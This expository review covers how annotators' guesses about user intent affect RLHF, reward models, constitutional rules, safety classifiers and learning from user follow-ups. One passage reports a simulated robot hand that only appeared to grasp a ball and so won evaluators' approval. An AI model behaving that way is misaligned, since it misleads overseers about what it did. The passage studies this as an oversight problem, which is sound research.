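The usual check, agreement with human labels, can miss this bias. When Haiku rated comments from 0 to 100 and flagged as many as the annotators had, its kappa with them was 0.31, compared with 0.26 for the open model Gemma 3. But Haiku's labels still showed toxicity rising with depth, while Gemma's showed a fall close to the one in the annotators' labels. Yue and Vance also prove that a labeller with a kappa of 0.9 and the same flagging rate could produce anything from a fall of 1.30 points per level to a rise of 1.65.

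Researchers can correct for such mistakes if people label a random sample of the texts. Wang and Li (2026), in *Beyond Hard Labels*, describe a correction that replaces the model's label g for each text with

g + (S / π) × (Y − g)

where Y is the human label, π is the chance that people label the text, and S is 1 if they do and 0 if they don't. Suppose the model gives ten harmless comments a toxicity of 0.9 each, and people label one of them, so π is 0.1. Its corrected value is 0.9 + 10 × (0 − 0.9) = −8.1. This is meaningless for a single comment, but the other nine values add up to 8.1, so the total for the ten is 0, as it should be.

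Wang and Li applied this to three current models and three datasets. They found that keeping a model's probabilities, rather than only its top label, reduced the error in estimates of how hate speech and other categories varied between sources by 3% to 21%. Without the correction, probabilities were better in only five of nine comparisons. Yue and Vance used a related method that chooses the most informative comments for people to label, and found that a thousand human labels were enough to rule out Haiku's false rise.

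These corrections move the results towards what human annotators would have said. The crowd annotators in Yue and Vance's study saw each comment on its own and had not written the comments themselves, so if they misjudged what the writers meant, the corrected figures would include their mistakes.

### Written rules are ambiguous too

Developers can also replace many individual labels with a written list of principles. In Constitutional AI, a method from Anthropic, a model compares responses against such principles, and its judgements become preference data. This moves the problem of interpretation from the user's request to the principles. *Statutory Construction and Interpretation for Artificial Intelligence* (He, Nadeem and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of GPT-4 playing a lift operator that must not let humans come to harm. When told of a deadly virus and a strict lockdown, it shut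 a couple in the lift for their safety, but later released them because confinement might do more harm than good.

To measure how much interpretations differ, the researchers adapted 56 rules from the principles Anthropic had published for its Claude models. Five open language models judged whether real chatbot conversations complied with each rule. For 20 of the rules, at least one model disagreed with the others on more than half of a first set of 1,000 conversations. For two of these rules, including one that a response must "indicate a desire solely for humanity's benefit", there was disagreement on more than 85% of the conversations.

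A single dissent is a low threshold for disagreement, since five judges who each independently said "complies" 90% of the time would fail to be unanimous in 41% of cases. The researchers may also have created some of the disagreement when they reworded the rules. Judges use Anthropic's original rules to choose which of two responses is better in some respect, while the reworded versions set requirements for every response. One judge might say that a pasta recipe breaks a rule about humanity's benefit because it doesn't mention it, while another might say that the rule doesn't apply. That dispute would not arise if the judges were comparing two recipes.

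He and colleagues tried two remedies based on legal practice. The first was to instruct the judges how to read a rule. The researchers wrote 12 instructions: a narrow one that keeps to the text, a broad one that looks to the rule's purpose, and ten based on more specific legal conventions. They tested these on the five most disputed rules with 5,000 conversations, measuring disagreement by the entropy of the judges' answers. For all five rules, entropy was highest or nearly the highest when the judges had no instruction. Many of the instructions reduced disagreement over a rule against making assumptions about the user, but only a few did so for the rule about humanity's benefit.

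The second remedy rewrites the rule. One model applies it under each of the 12 instructions, which simulates 12 interpreters, and another model revises the wording to make their answers more alike. In the researchers' notation, the aim is to find the set of rules C that minimises

max D(s) + λΩ(C)

where D(s) is the disagreement over conversation s, the maximum picks out the most disputed conversation, and Ω(C) is a penalty for undesirable features such as length or large changes to the text. The weight λ sets how much the penalty matters. He and colleagues report that the rewritten rules also made judgements significantly more consistent.

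But interpreters can agree on a reading the drafters didn't intend. If the rule about humanity's benefit became "The response must not express a wish for power", judges would probably agree about nearly every recipe. The drafters might have wanted something broader, such as advice that takes account of people other than the user. A penalty for large changes keeps the new wording close to the old, but the formula doesn't measure what the drafters meant. A developer could find out by asking the drafters to judge some of the disputed conversations, which would provide first-party labels for the rule. Courts can sometimes consult records of how legislators debated a law, but He and colleagues point out that the principles written for AI models come with no such record.

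## How do annotators' guesses about users' intentions shape AI assistants?

The clearest public account of annotators guessing what an assistant's users want dates from 2022, when OpenAI built InstructGPT. Ouyang and colleagues hired about 40 contractors through the freelancing site Upwork and the labelling company Scale AI. They told the contractors to infer what each prompt's writer wanted and to skip prompts where the task was very unclear. Customers wrote about 80% of the 33,207 prompts in the reward model's training data, and the contractors wrote the rest.

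The instructions for the final evaluation called for responses that follow the user's intention, including by "answering the question they meant to ask, even if they mis-asked it". For borderline cases, the test was which response the annotator would rather receive from a customer assistant. An annotator who applies this test to the board request may choose the summary they would want themselves. In Coyne's terms, annotators who infer a user's intent provide evidence, but this test is about their own preferences.

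Two annotators agreed on which response was better 72.6% of the time. They would agree about that often if every comparison split annotators about 84–16. The actual comparisons probably included many easy ones and some that were much closer. On a request that divides annotators 60–40, two of them would agree only 52% of the time.

Agreement among annotators doesn't show that they guessed correctly. Ouyang and colleagues acknowledged that annotators might have guessed wrong, and noted that they couldn't see the context in which customers would use a response. The main evaluation had the same weakness. Annotators preferred the largest InstructGPT model to its predecessor, GPT-3, 85% of the time, but nobody asked the customers who had written the prompts which responses they preferred. The researchers also checked the results with new annotators who had produced no training data. This check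 could reveal whether the model had learned the first group's quirks, but it couldn't detect a misreading that both groups shared.

Annotators marked 7.9% of the reward model's training prompts as ambiguous. The true share was probably higher, because annotators could skip the least clear prompts and had no reason to mark a prompt as ambiguous if they noticed only one reading.

To save money, the researchers usually had only one contractor label each comparison, so the data rarely showed whether contractors disagreed. Each contractor ranked four to nine responses to a prompt, which produced 6 to 36 training pairs. A contractor who misread the board request could therefore get the whole set wrong.

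### What developers have published since

Developers have generally disclosed little about who makes these judgements today. *The 2024 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Bommasani et al., 2025) found that most companies remained opaque about data labour, even after disclosing new information on other subjects. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman et al., 2025) scored 13 companies and found that the average had fallen from 58 to about 41 out of 100, though it also used different criteria. Training data was among the subjects on which companies disclosed least. The new criteria include whether a company publishes its instructions to data workers, which outsiders would need to find out how annotators handle unclear requests.

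Anthropic discloses only some information about its training data and the people who help produce it. Stanford CRFM's *Anthropic Transparency Report* lists human annotation, Anthropic's own products and model-generated data among the company's data sources. According to Anthropic's *Transparency Hub*, training data may include user feedback and data that users have explicitly allowed the company to use. The system card for Claude Opus 4.8, as quoted in ConductAtlas' *Provision record*, adds that workers from outside platforms help through "preference selection, safety evaluation, and adversarial testing". That passage covers fair pay and safe workplaces, but not how many people choose between responses, how often they agree, or whether they have to guess what users meant. The section on crowd workers in Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos Preview is less than a page long.

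Language models now do some of the guessing too. In *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025), models including GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and DeepSeek-V3 labelled preference data for the reward models. The labelling models followed almost the same guidelines as the human annotators and saw up to eight labelled examples before judging a new pair.

Users can also judge the responses to their own requests. This removes the need to guess what they meant, but *Users as Annotators* (2025) points out that users may be less committed than full-time annotators. Its model gives each user an attentiveness score from 0 (choosing at random) to 1 (choosing as carefully as an ideal annotator). The developer can't observe this score and has to estimate it from the user's choices.

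### How a 60–40 split becomes 98%

How far reinforcement learning amplifies a majority among annotators depends on the penalty for drifting from the starting model. Suppose 60% of annotators assume that the board request asks for a directors' summary and prefer response A, while 40% assume that it asks for the gist of the board's own report and prefer response B. The reward model learns from each comparison by reducing this loss:

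loss = −log σ(r_w − r_l)

Here r_w is the score of the response the annotator preferred, r_l is the score of the other response, and σ converts the difference between the scores into a probability. Ouyang and colleagues averaged this loss over all the pairs of responses to a prompt.

Let d be the score of A minus the score of B. The average loss over the annotators is then

L(d) = −0.6 log σ(d) − 0.4 log σ(−d)

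Like the soft-label loss, this loss is lowest when the model's probability matches the split, so σ(d) = 0.6 and d = ln(0.6/0.4) ≈ 0.405. At this point the reward model accurately represents the split.

The distortion comes in the next stage, when the developer trains the chatbot to earn high scores. Let q be the probability that the chatbot writes A, and suppose that it starts at 0.5. Training maximises

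q × r_A + (1 − q) × r_B − β × KL

The first two terms are the chatbot's average score. KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the chatbot has drifted from its starting probabilities, and β sets the size of the penalty for drifting. With equal starting probabilities, KL = q ln(q/0.5) + (1 − q) ln((1 − q)/0.5).

At the maximum, a small increase in q adds as much to the average score as to the penalty, which happens when ln(q/(1 − q)) = d/β. With β = 0.1, d/β is 0.405/0.1, or about 4.05, so the odds in favour of A are e^4.05, or about 58 to 1. The chatbot therefore writes the directors' summary about 98% of the time.

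The drift penalty doesn't prevent this because it is small compared with the possible gain. Going from producing A half the time to always producing it raises the average score by half of 0.405, or about 0.20, but adds a penalty of only 0.1 × ln 2, or about 0.07.

For this example, the final odds are (0.6/0.4) raised to the power 1/β:

| Penalty β | Odds of a directors' summary | Probability |
|---|---|---|
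| 1 | 1.5 to 1 | 60% |
| 0.5 | 2.25 to 1 | 69% |
| 0.1 | 58 to 1 | 98% |
| 0.02 | about 640 million to 1 | nearly 100% |

A chatbot would reproduce the annotators' split only with a penalty of 1, and Ouyang and colleagues used 0.02. InstructGPT may have been far less certain about ambiguous requests than that penalty implies, because real training stops before it reaches the theoretical maximum, and a chatbot chooses among far more than two responses. The result also depends on which response the chatbot favoured before this training. If it had initially favoured the gist by 4 to 1, it would still write the directors' summary about 94% of the time with a penalty of 0.1.

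This certainty can do harm or good, depending on what users want. If 60% of users want a directors' summary, always writing one is the best single guess, and training lowers the share of wrong summaries from 50% to about 40%. But if only 40% want one, as in the earlier illustration, training raises that share to about 60%. The reward model's scores would look the same in both cases.

### Why annotators prefer different responses

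Disagreement between annotators is visible only when several of them judge the same pair of responses. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Diverging Preferences*, studied two datasets with multiple judgements per pair. In MultiPref, four people judged each of about 10,000 pairs. In HelpSteer2, which has about 12,000 pairs, three to five people scored each response from 1 to 5. The usual release of HelpSteer2 leaves out pairs with high disagreement, but Zhang and colleagues obtained and published the individual judgements for both datasets.

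They called a pair divergent if annotators preferred different responses, unless all their preferences were slight or ties. This was true of 39% of MultiPref pairs and 24% of HelpSteer2 pairs. The researchers then read samples of these pairs and recorded the likely causes. The percentages below add up to more than 100 because a pair can have several causes.

| Cause of disagreement | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
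|---|---|---|
| Underspecified task | 20% | 22% |
| Length and amount of detail | 38% | 44% |
| Format | 20% | 32% |
| Aesthetic taste | 14% | 22% |
| Technical complexity | 10% | 10% |
| Refusing for safety reasons | 16% | 0% |
| Refusing for lack of ability | 4% | 4% |
| Complying or refusing | 5% | 4% |
| Two different refusals | 20% | 0% |
| Errors in the responses | 14% | 24% |

"Underspecified task" here covers any pair of responses that address different valid interpretations, so it includes ambiguity in the narrower sense. In one example, a user writes, "Pretend you are a postgresql server" (PostgreSQL is database software). One response describes itself as a robust and scalable server, while the other displays a command prompt and waits for input. An annotator's choice depends on whether they think the user wanted a description or a simulation.

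About a fifth of the contested pairs had this cause, which is roughly 8% of all MultiPref pairs and 5% of all HelpSteer2 pairs. These figures are close to the 7.9% of prompts that InstructGPT's annotators marked as ambiguous, although they measure different things. They are also rough, because Zhang and colleagues developed the categories on 100 contested pairs from each dataset, and their agreement with one another on another 50 from each was 0.58 to 0.59 after adjusting for chance.

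Guesses about the user probably explain some of the other disagreements too. One user asked whether a gold or silver necklace is the better gift, and the chatbot gave one answer of 356 words and another of 53. The researchers classed this as a disagreement about length. But an annotator may choose the short answer because they picture someone hurrying to a shop, or the long one because they picture someone planning an anniversary. Researchers can't use preference data to separate these guesses from the annotators' own tastes, or from the inconsistent answers some annotators give.

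### Can a reward model recognise a split?

In the worked example, the reward model reproduced the 60–40 split because it was trained on many judgements of the same pair. A real reward model also has to score responses that weren't in its training data, so it needs to predict from the text whether a pair will divide people. Zhang and colleagues tested this by training standard reward models, based on the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3, on either the majority's choice or every annotator's choice. The table gives the average probability that each model assigned to the response it scored higher.

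| Test pairs | MultiPref, majority | MultiPref, all labels | HelpSteer2, majority | HelpSteer2, all labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High agreement | 0.786 | 0.669 | 0.751 | 0.718 |
| Divergent | 0.798 | 0.663 | 0.722 | 0.678 |
| Mostly judged a tie | 0.663 | 0.580 | 0.673 | 0.631 |

On MultiPref, the model trained on majority choices was slightly more confident about divergent pairs than about pairs on which annotators agreed. Training on every annotator's choice made the model less confident about everything but barely helped it distinguish the two kinds of pair. The models did somewhat better on HelpSteer2, although the differences were still small.

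A single score per response also represents disagreement between annotators poorly. If two responses have similar scores, annotators may find them equally good, or half may strongly prefer each. To separate these cases, Zhang and colleagues trained a reward model that predicts an average score and a spread for each response. It counts a difference of less than 0.5 between two responses as a tie, and a difference of 1.5 or more as a strong preference.

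For example, suppose A leads B by 0.3 on average. If the spread (standard deviation) of the difference is 0.5, the model predicts that about 60% of annotators will call the pair a tie and almost nobody will strongly prefer either. If the spread is 2, it predicts that only 20% will call it a tie, 27% will strongly prefer A, and 18% will strongly prefer B. The second prediction fits the board request much better.

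The researchers measured how often each model ranked a random divergent pair as more divisive than a random pair with high agreement. Guessing would score 0.5, and the standard models scored between 0.44 and 0.49. The model with averages and spreads scored 0.615 on MultiPref and 0.582 on HelpSteer2, and it predicted which response annotators preferred as well as the standard models did. A related model, which predicts how many annotators will give each score from 1 to 5, reached 0.648 on HelpSteer2 but was slightly less accurate at predicting preferences.

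This is an improvement, but a developer who used these models to filter training data would still miss many contested pairs and discard many uncontested ones. The models also don't identify why people disagree. Disagreement over bullet points could produce the same spread as disagreement over what a request means, but only the second is a reason to find out more about the user.

Zhang and colleagues found that language models acting as judges have the same weakness. On the MultiPref dataset, a judge declared a winner in 74% of the pairs where annotators' preferences diverged and 73% of the pairs where they largely agreed. In a separate test, a judge scored clarifying questions lower than answers covering several interpretations. A developer who chooses between chatbots by such scores may therefore favour the one that commits to a guess.

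### Stating the context before comparing responses

A developer could tell annotators, "The user is preparing papers for the directors," so that they don't have to imagine who sent the board request. In *Improving Context-Aware Preference Modeling for Language Models*, Pitis, Xiao and colleagues (2024) argue for first settling the context and then deciding which response is better in that context. In their formal model, a user has an intent and writes a prompt that only partly specifies it. The annotator "implicitly infers" an intent from the prompt and then chooses a response to suit it.

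The researchers prove that the reward model's error can't be larger than the sum of two parts:

|Δ − Δ̂| ≤ |Δ_c − Δ̂_c| + |Δ̂_c − Δ̂_ĉ|

Δ is how much more the user values response A than response B, and Δ̂ is the model's estimate. The true context is c and the guessed context is ĉ. The first term on the right is the error the model would make even if it knew the true context, and the second is how much its estimate changes when it uses the guessed context instead.

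Suppose the user wants the gist of the board's report, so B is better than A by 2 points and Δ is −2. Given this context, the model would estimate Δ at −1.8, an error of only 0.2. Without it, the model wrongly infers that the user wants a directors' summary and estimates Δ at +1.7. The wrong context accounts for 3.5 points of the total error of 3.7, so adding a sentence about the user's purpose would help this model much more than collecting more comparisons.

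This works only if a reward model uses the context. To test that, Pitis and colleagues had GPT-4 Turbo write more than 20,000 examples in which the better response depends on the context. In one, a user wants a five-paragraph essay on why pineapple belongs on pizza. A student in a nutrition class should prefer the essay with facts about vitamins and history, while a student in a business competition should prefer the one about pizzeria sales. Each pair of essays appears with both contexts, so a model that doesn't use them would be expected to score 50%. The table shows accuracy when the context was a scenario like these or a short statement of what the response should contain.

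| Model | No context | With scenario | With short statement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary 7B reward model | 51% | 75% | 87% |
| Same model, trained to use context | 51% | 96% | 99% |
| Llama 3 70B Instruct | 52% | 81% | 93% |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 50% | 75% | 90% |

The trained model's training examples came from the same source as its test examples, which helps explain its near-perfect scores. GPT-4 Turbo also wrote the examples to be easy to judge once the context was known, and people agreed with its answers in at least 95% of a small sample.

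Results on real preferences were weaker. The researchers took 1,000 comparisons from Chatbot Arena, a site where people compare two chatbots' responses. Nobody had recorded what those people wanted, so GPT-4 guessed a context from the prompt and the two responses. Adding its guess raised the trained model's accuracy from 77.2% to 78.1%. When GPT-4 also saw which response the person had preferred, the context it wrote raised accuracy to 90.9%. That context could have revealed the preferred response, so 90.9% is not a realistic target. Still, the comparison suggests a guessed context can't replace information about the user.

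Models sometimes failed to follow even explicit instructions. In one test, the context included a request for examples of bad responses and an instruction to rate poor responses more highly. Fully following that instruction would have reversed the trained model's usual choices, lowering its agreement with people's preferences on Chatbot Arena from 77% to 23%. Its agreement fell only to 52%. GPT-4 Turbo did better, with 39%.

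A user's earlier choices might provide some of the missing context. Pitis and colleagues invented five user profiles and had GPT-4 Turbo choose between responses as each user would. Without a profile, the trained model predicted 53% of these choices. With a profile that GPT-4 Turbo had inferred from 32 of the user's earlier choices, it predicted 76%, close to the 80% it achieved with the true profile. Real users are probably less predictable than invented ones. A profile also can't settle whether a user wants a summary for directors or the gist of a board report, because the same person may want one on Monday and the other on Tuesday.

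### Writing down the intent for safety classifiers

Developers often use a separate model, a safety classifier, to decide whether a request is harmful. The decision can depend heavily on what the user wants, because people may disguise malicious requests as fiction or use alarming words in harmless questions. Most classifiers label the request directly. In *Paved with True Intents*, Ferrao, Müller-Hof and colleagues (2026) instead trained classifiers to generate a description of the user's intent first, using AIMS, a dataset of intents written by humans.

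The researchers started with an existing safety dataset and selected requests that other classifiers gave a 35% to 65% chance of being harmful. Annotators read only the request itself, described the user's goal in a sentence and judged whether the request was harmful. They made 1,724 annotations of 1,275 requests. Their agreement on whether requests were harmful was 0.55 after adjusting for chance, and their judgments matched the original dataset's labels for only 72% of the requests.

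In the most successful version, a model based on Llama 3.1 8B wrote out its reasoning, a statement of intent and a verdict, and reinforcement learning rewarded the result with

R = R_format × R_label × R_length × R_intent

The four parts are multiplied together, so an answer with the wrong verdict scores zero however well it describes the intent. Another language model scored R_intent by checking whether the stated intent kept the important parts of the annotator's description. This check penalises a classifier that reaches the right verdict for the wrong reason.

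Ferrao and colleagues tested the classifiers on five other safety datasets and measured F1 for harmful requests. A model rewarded only for its format and verdict averaged 0.818. Adding rewards for length and intent raised the average to 0.836, above the 0.815 that GPT-5.4 scored without special training. The first model also had to state an intent, so the improvement comes from rewarding that statement rather than just requiring it.

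The gain was small and uneven. The 95% intervals for the two averages overlap slightly (0.807–0.830 and 0.824–0.847). F1 rose from 0.904 to 0.958 on a test of whether classifiers wrongly flag harmless requests, but fell from 0.833 to 0.808 on another dataset. The researchers also tried a different method, which trained the model to prefer the annotator's intent to a wrong one that led to the wrong verdict. The version they selected scored 0.812, which overstates the method's performance, because ten versions averaged 0.795. That is hardly above the 0.792 of a model trained only to copy the annotators' intents and verdicts.

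The "true intents" in the title are third-party labels. Annotators saw only the text of the request, and no user confirmed their descriptions. Someone who asks how a poison works might be researching a novel or planning a murder, so an annotator who writes "wants to harm someone" is guessing, but the classifier is trained to treat that guess as fact. The language model that judged intents also makes mistakes. In a sample of 100 cases, it agreed with an expert 74% of the time, while a second person agreed with the expert 80% of the time. Still, a written intent has a practical advantage over a verdict alone, because a reviewer can see the intent the classifier inferred and correct it. In several cases, the simpler model correctly described a harmless goal but flagged the request anyway, which suggests that alarming words triggered the flag.

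### What annotators believe about the AI

An annotator's choice also depends on what they think the AI can do. Someone who believes a chatbot can open the user's files may expect it to start summarising the board's report at once, while someone who doubts it may prefer a response that asks for the text. *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF* (Dandekar, Deshmukh and colleagues, 2025) studied such beliefs using self-driving cars. A perfect driver should take a short road along a cliff, but a car that sometimes swerves should take a longer road inland. An annotator who overestimates the car may teach it to take the cliff road.

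Their model therefore predicts an annotator's choices from how well things would turn out if the car drove as the annotator expects, rather than perfectly. For a simplified setting, the researchers prove that if an annotator misjudges the long-term value of an action by δ, the trained system's expected return falls by at most δ/(1 − γ), where γ is the weight of each future step relative to the one before. With γ = 0.9, the loss could be up to ten times the misjudgement.

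To test whether such beliefs affect real choices, the researchers showed one group a video of a simulated car driving well and another a video of it drifting across lanes and crashing. A third group saw no video. Everyone then compared pairs of legal driving clips, one faster and one more cautious. People who saw the crashes chose the cautious clips more often than people who saw the good driving (p = 0.015), but the effect was small, and neither group differed significantly from the group that saw no video. The researchers excluded 113 of the 259 participants for failing quality checks. Their analysis covered 46 people in each group and used only answers given with extreme confidence.

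In a simulated grid with a dangerous cliff, training usually worked best when annotators had accurate beliefs about the agent's control over its movements. When the agent moved at random 50% of the time, training on the choices of an annotator who knew this gave an average return of −7.4, compared with −8.5 for an annotator who assumed perfect control. But when the agent moved at random 10% of the time, the annotator who assumed perfect control did better (3.1 against 1.5). Dandekar and colleagues suggest telling annotators about a system's known limitations and regularly showing them its latest behaviour. They didn't test this with chatbots.

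Annotators can also be wrong about what the AI has just done. In a 2017 experiment, people watched videos of a simulated robot hand that was supposed to grasp a ball. Sometimes the hand was only in front of the ball but appeared from the camera's angle to be holding it, so people approved. Lang and Forré (2025), in *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight*, propose treating such approval as a response to what the person believed they saw. The system would then learn that people like the hand to grasp the ball, not hover in front of it.

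In their theory, an evaluator values behaviour by its features. The true value G of a piece of behaviour and the feedback F that the evaluator gives are

G = Σ (actual strength of each feature × its value)

F = Σ (believed strength of each feature × its value)

If the developer knows what the evaluator believed, they can use the feedback to work out the value of each feature, and use those values to calculate G. Suppose there are two features, "grasping" and "hovering". The evaluator sees a hovering hand, believes it is grasping and gives a score of 1. The developer can conclude that grasping is worth 1, but learns nothing about the value of hovering, because the evaluator didn't think the hand was hovering. If the evaluator then recognises the hovering in a second video, filmed from the side, and gives a score of 0, the developer can conclude that hovering is worth 0. Lang and Forré prove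 more generally that the feedback determines the value of all possible behaviour if the evaluator's beliefs cover enough different combinations of features.

The same reasoning could apply to beliefs about users. If annotators recorded that they read the board request as asking for a directors' summary, the developer could treat their choice of response A as evidence about how to write such a summary, rather than evidence that this user wanted one. But Lang and Forré's work is purely theoretical and assumes that the developer knows what the evaluator believed. They suggest using the internal representations of large AI models to approximate those beliefs, but they haven't tested this.

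## Can models learn from what speakers and listeners do instead?

People show how they understood a request when they act on it, and they often object when somebody has misunderstood them. Suppose a manager sends the board request to a colleague, who writes a briefing for the directors. The briefing shows how the colleague read the request. A reply of "No, I just wanted to know what the board's report says" would show what the manager meant. A developer can train a model on such actions and replies without anyone having to annotate them. Another option is to have the model infer a speaker's meaning from the words they chose and the words they could have chosen instead.

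### What listeners do with an instruction

In *Continual Learning for Grounded Instruction Generation by Observing Human Following Behavior*, Kojima, Suhr and Artzi (2021) trained a system on players' actions in CerealBar, a game in which a leader and a follower collect sets of cards from a landscape of houses, mountains and ponds. The leader sees the whole map, while the follower sees only part of it and relies on the leader's instructions. The system played the leader. A planning program chose the cards and a path for the human follower, and a language model described the path.

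The speaker here is a machine, so its intended meaning is on record as the planned path. The path that the player takes is evidence of the inferred meaning. After each instruction, players saw their own path from above, but not the plan, and answered two yes/no questions. Had they followed every part of the instruction and found everything correct? Was the instruction grammatical and well written? Kojima and colleagues then made training examples by three rules:

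- If the player answered "no" to either question, the instruction becomes a negative example for the planned path, and training makes the model less likely to write it for that path.
- If the player answered "yes" to both, the instruction becomes a positive example for the path the player took.
- If the player answered "yes" to both and also carried out the plan, the instruction becomes a positive example for the planned path too.

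Suppose the plan sends the player to a black heart straight ahead, but the model writes "grab the black heart to your left", and there is one there too. The player takes that one and answers "yes" twice. The instruction failed to convey the plan but correctly described what the player did, so the second rule stores it with the player's path as its meaning.

This rule uses the listener's interpretation as the label. That causes errors when annotators guess what users meant by their requests, but it is reasonable here because the model is learning to give instructions, and to do that well it has to predict how listeners will interpret them.

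Negative examples need special treatment. Training on a positive example raises the logarithm of the instruction's probability, which can't go above zero. Training on a negative example lowers it, and there is no floor. Cutting the probability from 0.1 to 0.01 lowers the logarithm by 2.3, cutting it from 0.01 to 0.001 lowers it by another 2.3, and so on without end, so a few bad instructions could dominate the training. Kojima and colleagues therefore multiplied the effect of each negative example by

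w = P_now / P_then

where P_then is the probability the model gave the instruction when it wrote it, and P_now is the probability under the model in training. If P_then was 0.02, the weight is 1 while P_now is also 0.02, but only 0.1 once P_now has fallen to 0.002. Mathematically, the weighted example pushes down the probability itself instead of its logarithm, and a probability can't fall below zero. Without the weights, negative examples made the system largely unusable.

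The model started from 7,147 examples of human instructions, then went through 14 rounds of games, with retraining after each. Players completed the planned task after 44.7% of instructions in the first round and 79.3% in the last. When the researchers brought the original model back for the final round, its rate was only 45.1%, so the gain didn't come just from players getting better at the game. In a separate experiment, a system that learned from players also had a higher overall completion rate than one trained on the same amount of data from games between people.

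But the instructions became shorter and their vocabulary shrank. Some of this was an improvement, since the model stopped mentioning landmarks that weren't there, but it also began to leave out landmarks that players needed. In samples of 100 failed instructions, the number that lacked necessary detail rose from 8 in the first round to 26 in the last. Failures fell from 68.5% to 26.8% of instructions over the same period, so the share of all instructions that failed and lacked necessary detail rose from about 5.5% to 7%.

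One possible reason is that players made up for the missing detail by exploring. A player who hears "collect two orange triangles" can wander until they find the triangles, and the third rule then counts the instruction as a success. The model was also trained on a growing share of its own sentences, which may have reinforced the words it already used most.

An action shows how someone understood an utterance only if a different understanding would have led to a different action. A player who goes to the wrong pond may still find the right card if there is only one card of that kind. In the office, a colleague who thinks the directors are the audience might write the same half-page as one who thinks the manager wants the gist. The manager would be satisfied, and the misunderstanding would appear only when a later request depended on the difference.

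The players' answers gave some protection against this. When Kojima and colleagues ignored the two questions and used only whether players completed the task, completion rates improved about as much, but players were less likely to say that everything in the instruction was correct. People can evidently carry out a plan even when they think the instruction is faulty.

### What users write next

A chatbot is usually the listener, so the evidence about its interpretation comes from the user's next message. *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions* (Kleine Buening, Hübotter and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a user who asks for a yes or no answer to whether water is wet, gets a full sentence, and complains. Language models can often correct their answer after such a complaint, and the paper's method trains the model to give the better answer the first time.

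It does this by calculating the probability of every token (a word or part of a word) in the original response twice. The first calculation uses only the conversation up to that point, and the second adds the user's follow-up to the prompt. The difference is the token's advantage:

A = log P(token | conversation, follow-up) − log P(token | conversation)

Suppose a chatbot answers the board request with a letter that begins "Dear directors", and the user replies that they wanted to know what the board's report says. If the follow-up lowers the probability of "directors" from 0.5 to 0.05, the advantage is −2.3, and training makes that word less likely after the board request. A word whose probability rises from 0.2 to 0.4 has an advantage of about +0.7, so training makes it more likely.

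The method needs no annotators or reward model, but the model itself has to interpret the follow-up. Kleine Buening and colleagues suggest that this is why some smaller or less thoroughly trained models gained less.

They trained the 8-billion-parameter model Qwen3-8B on about 50,000 exchanges from WildChat, a collection of real conversations with older GPT models. One version used conversations from a curated 3% of WildChat in which users had shown dissatisfaction, asked for corrections or given similar feedback. The other used a random sample.

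| Benchmark | Before training | Curated conversations | Random conversations |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlpacaEval 2.0 (general requests) | 49.3 | 51.9 | 50.7 |
| IFEval (following instructions) | 83.9 | 85.0 | 84.5 |
| ArenaHard-v2 (maths and coding) | 14.0 | 15.5 | 13.4 |
| ArenaHard-v2 (creative writing) | 13.7 | 16.2 | 14.0 |
| MMLU-Pro (knowledge) | 62.5 | 63.3 | 62.4 |

The gains are modest, and most of them shrink or disappear with random conversations. Learning from the follow-ups raised the smaller Qwen3-4B's AlpacaEval score from 37.9 to 46.1, while training it to imitate the responses in the data lowered the score to 18.9, so the gains don't come from copying those responses. None of these benchmarks measures whether the trained model correctly interprets what WildChat's users meant, so the evidence on that point is indirect.

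### How noisy are follow-ups?

An earlier study was less encouraging. Liu, Zhang and Choi (2025), in *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues*, labelled every user message after the first in 109 conversations. Feedback was common but hard to detect automatically. In the 34 conversations from WildChat, 30 of the users' second messages contained feedback, usually a complaint, a correction, a rephrased request or a request for more information. GPT-4o-mini found only 36% of the messages that contained feedback, and 39% of the messages it flagged contained none.

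Praise was rare and sometimes misleading. Requests that led to praise were slightly more toxic than average, and users often praised a model for answering an inappropriate request. Such praise is good evidence that the model understood the user, but a developer wouldn't want to train on it. Kleine Buening and colleagues also warn that people could deliberately use follow-ups to steer a model towards unsafe behaviour.

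Liu, Zhang and Choi then tested whether the content of complaints helps in training. GPT-4o-mini rewrote responses that users had complained about, either from the request alone or with the complaint in view. The researchers trained two 7-billion-parameter models on the rewritten responses and tested them on MT-Bench, which has short questions written for the purpose, and WildBench, which has longer and more complex requests from real users. These are the scores with WildChat data:

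| Model and benchmark | Rewritten from the request alone | Rewritten with the complaint |
|---|---|---|
| Vicuna, MT-Bench | 6.38 | 6.86 |
| Mistral, MT-Bench | 5.77 | 6.32 |
| Vicuna, WildBench | 28.0 | 23.4 |
| Mistral, WildBench | 51.7 | 31.8 |

Learning from the complaints improved performance on MT-Bench but worsened it on WildBench. One explanation the researchers offer is that WildBench's requests are clearer. A model that has learned to look for unstated wishes may follow the wording less closely, which is a disadvantage when the request already includes everything the user wants.

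These results don't directly contradict the later ones, because the two studies used follow-ups differently and trained different models. But *Different Feedback, Different Updates* (Li, Pan and colleagues, 2026) tested a version of Kleine Buening and colleagues' method on MemoryBench, a benchmark with simulated feedback, and found little benefit. The average score rose from 49.2 to 49.6 for one model and fell from 49.8 to 48.7 for another.

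Li and colleagues think the trouble is that a single message can contain several kinds of feedback. They had a language model split each follow-up into parts and compare each part with the original request. In real conversations, about 19% of the parts were corrections that any valid answer would have to reflect, such as fixing a factual error. Another 43% were optional refinements, such as adding an analogy, and 38% gave no reliable direction. Their method changes the model's default behaviour only in response to corrections. A separate component learns from the refinements and determines whether a new response needs one. This raised the two MemoryBench scores to 55.9 and 53.2. However, the improvement on requests from real users was only about one percentage point for the model whose figures they break down.

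By this definition, "I just wanted to know what the board's report says" is a refinement, because a directors' summary was also a valid answer to the user's words. Keeping it out of the default behaviour seems right, since the next person to type those words may want the opposite. But the component for refinements receives only the request and the draft response, so it can't predict which summary the next user wants either, unless earlier messages provide a clue. The follow-up that shows what a user meant comes only after the model has responded.

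### Simulated users and silent ones

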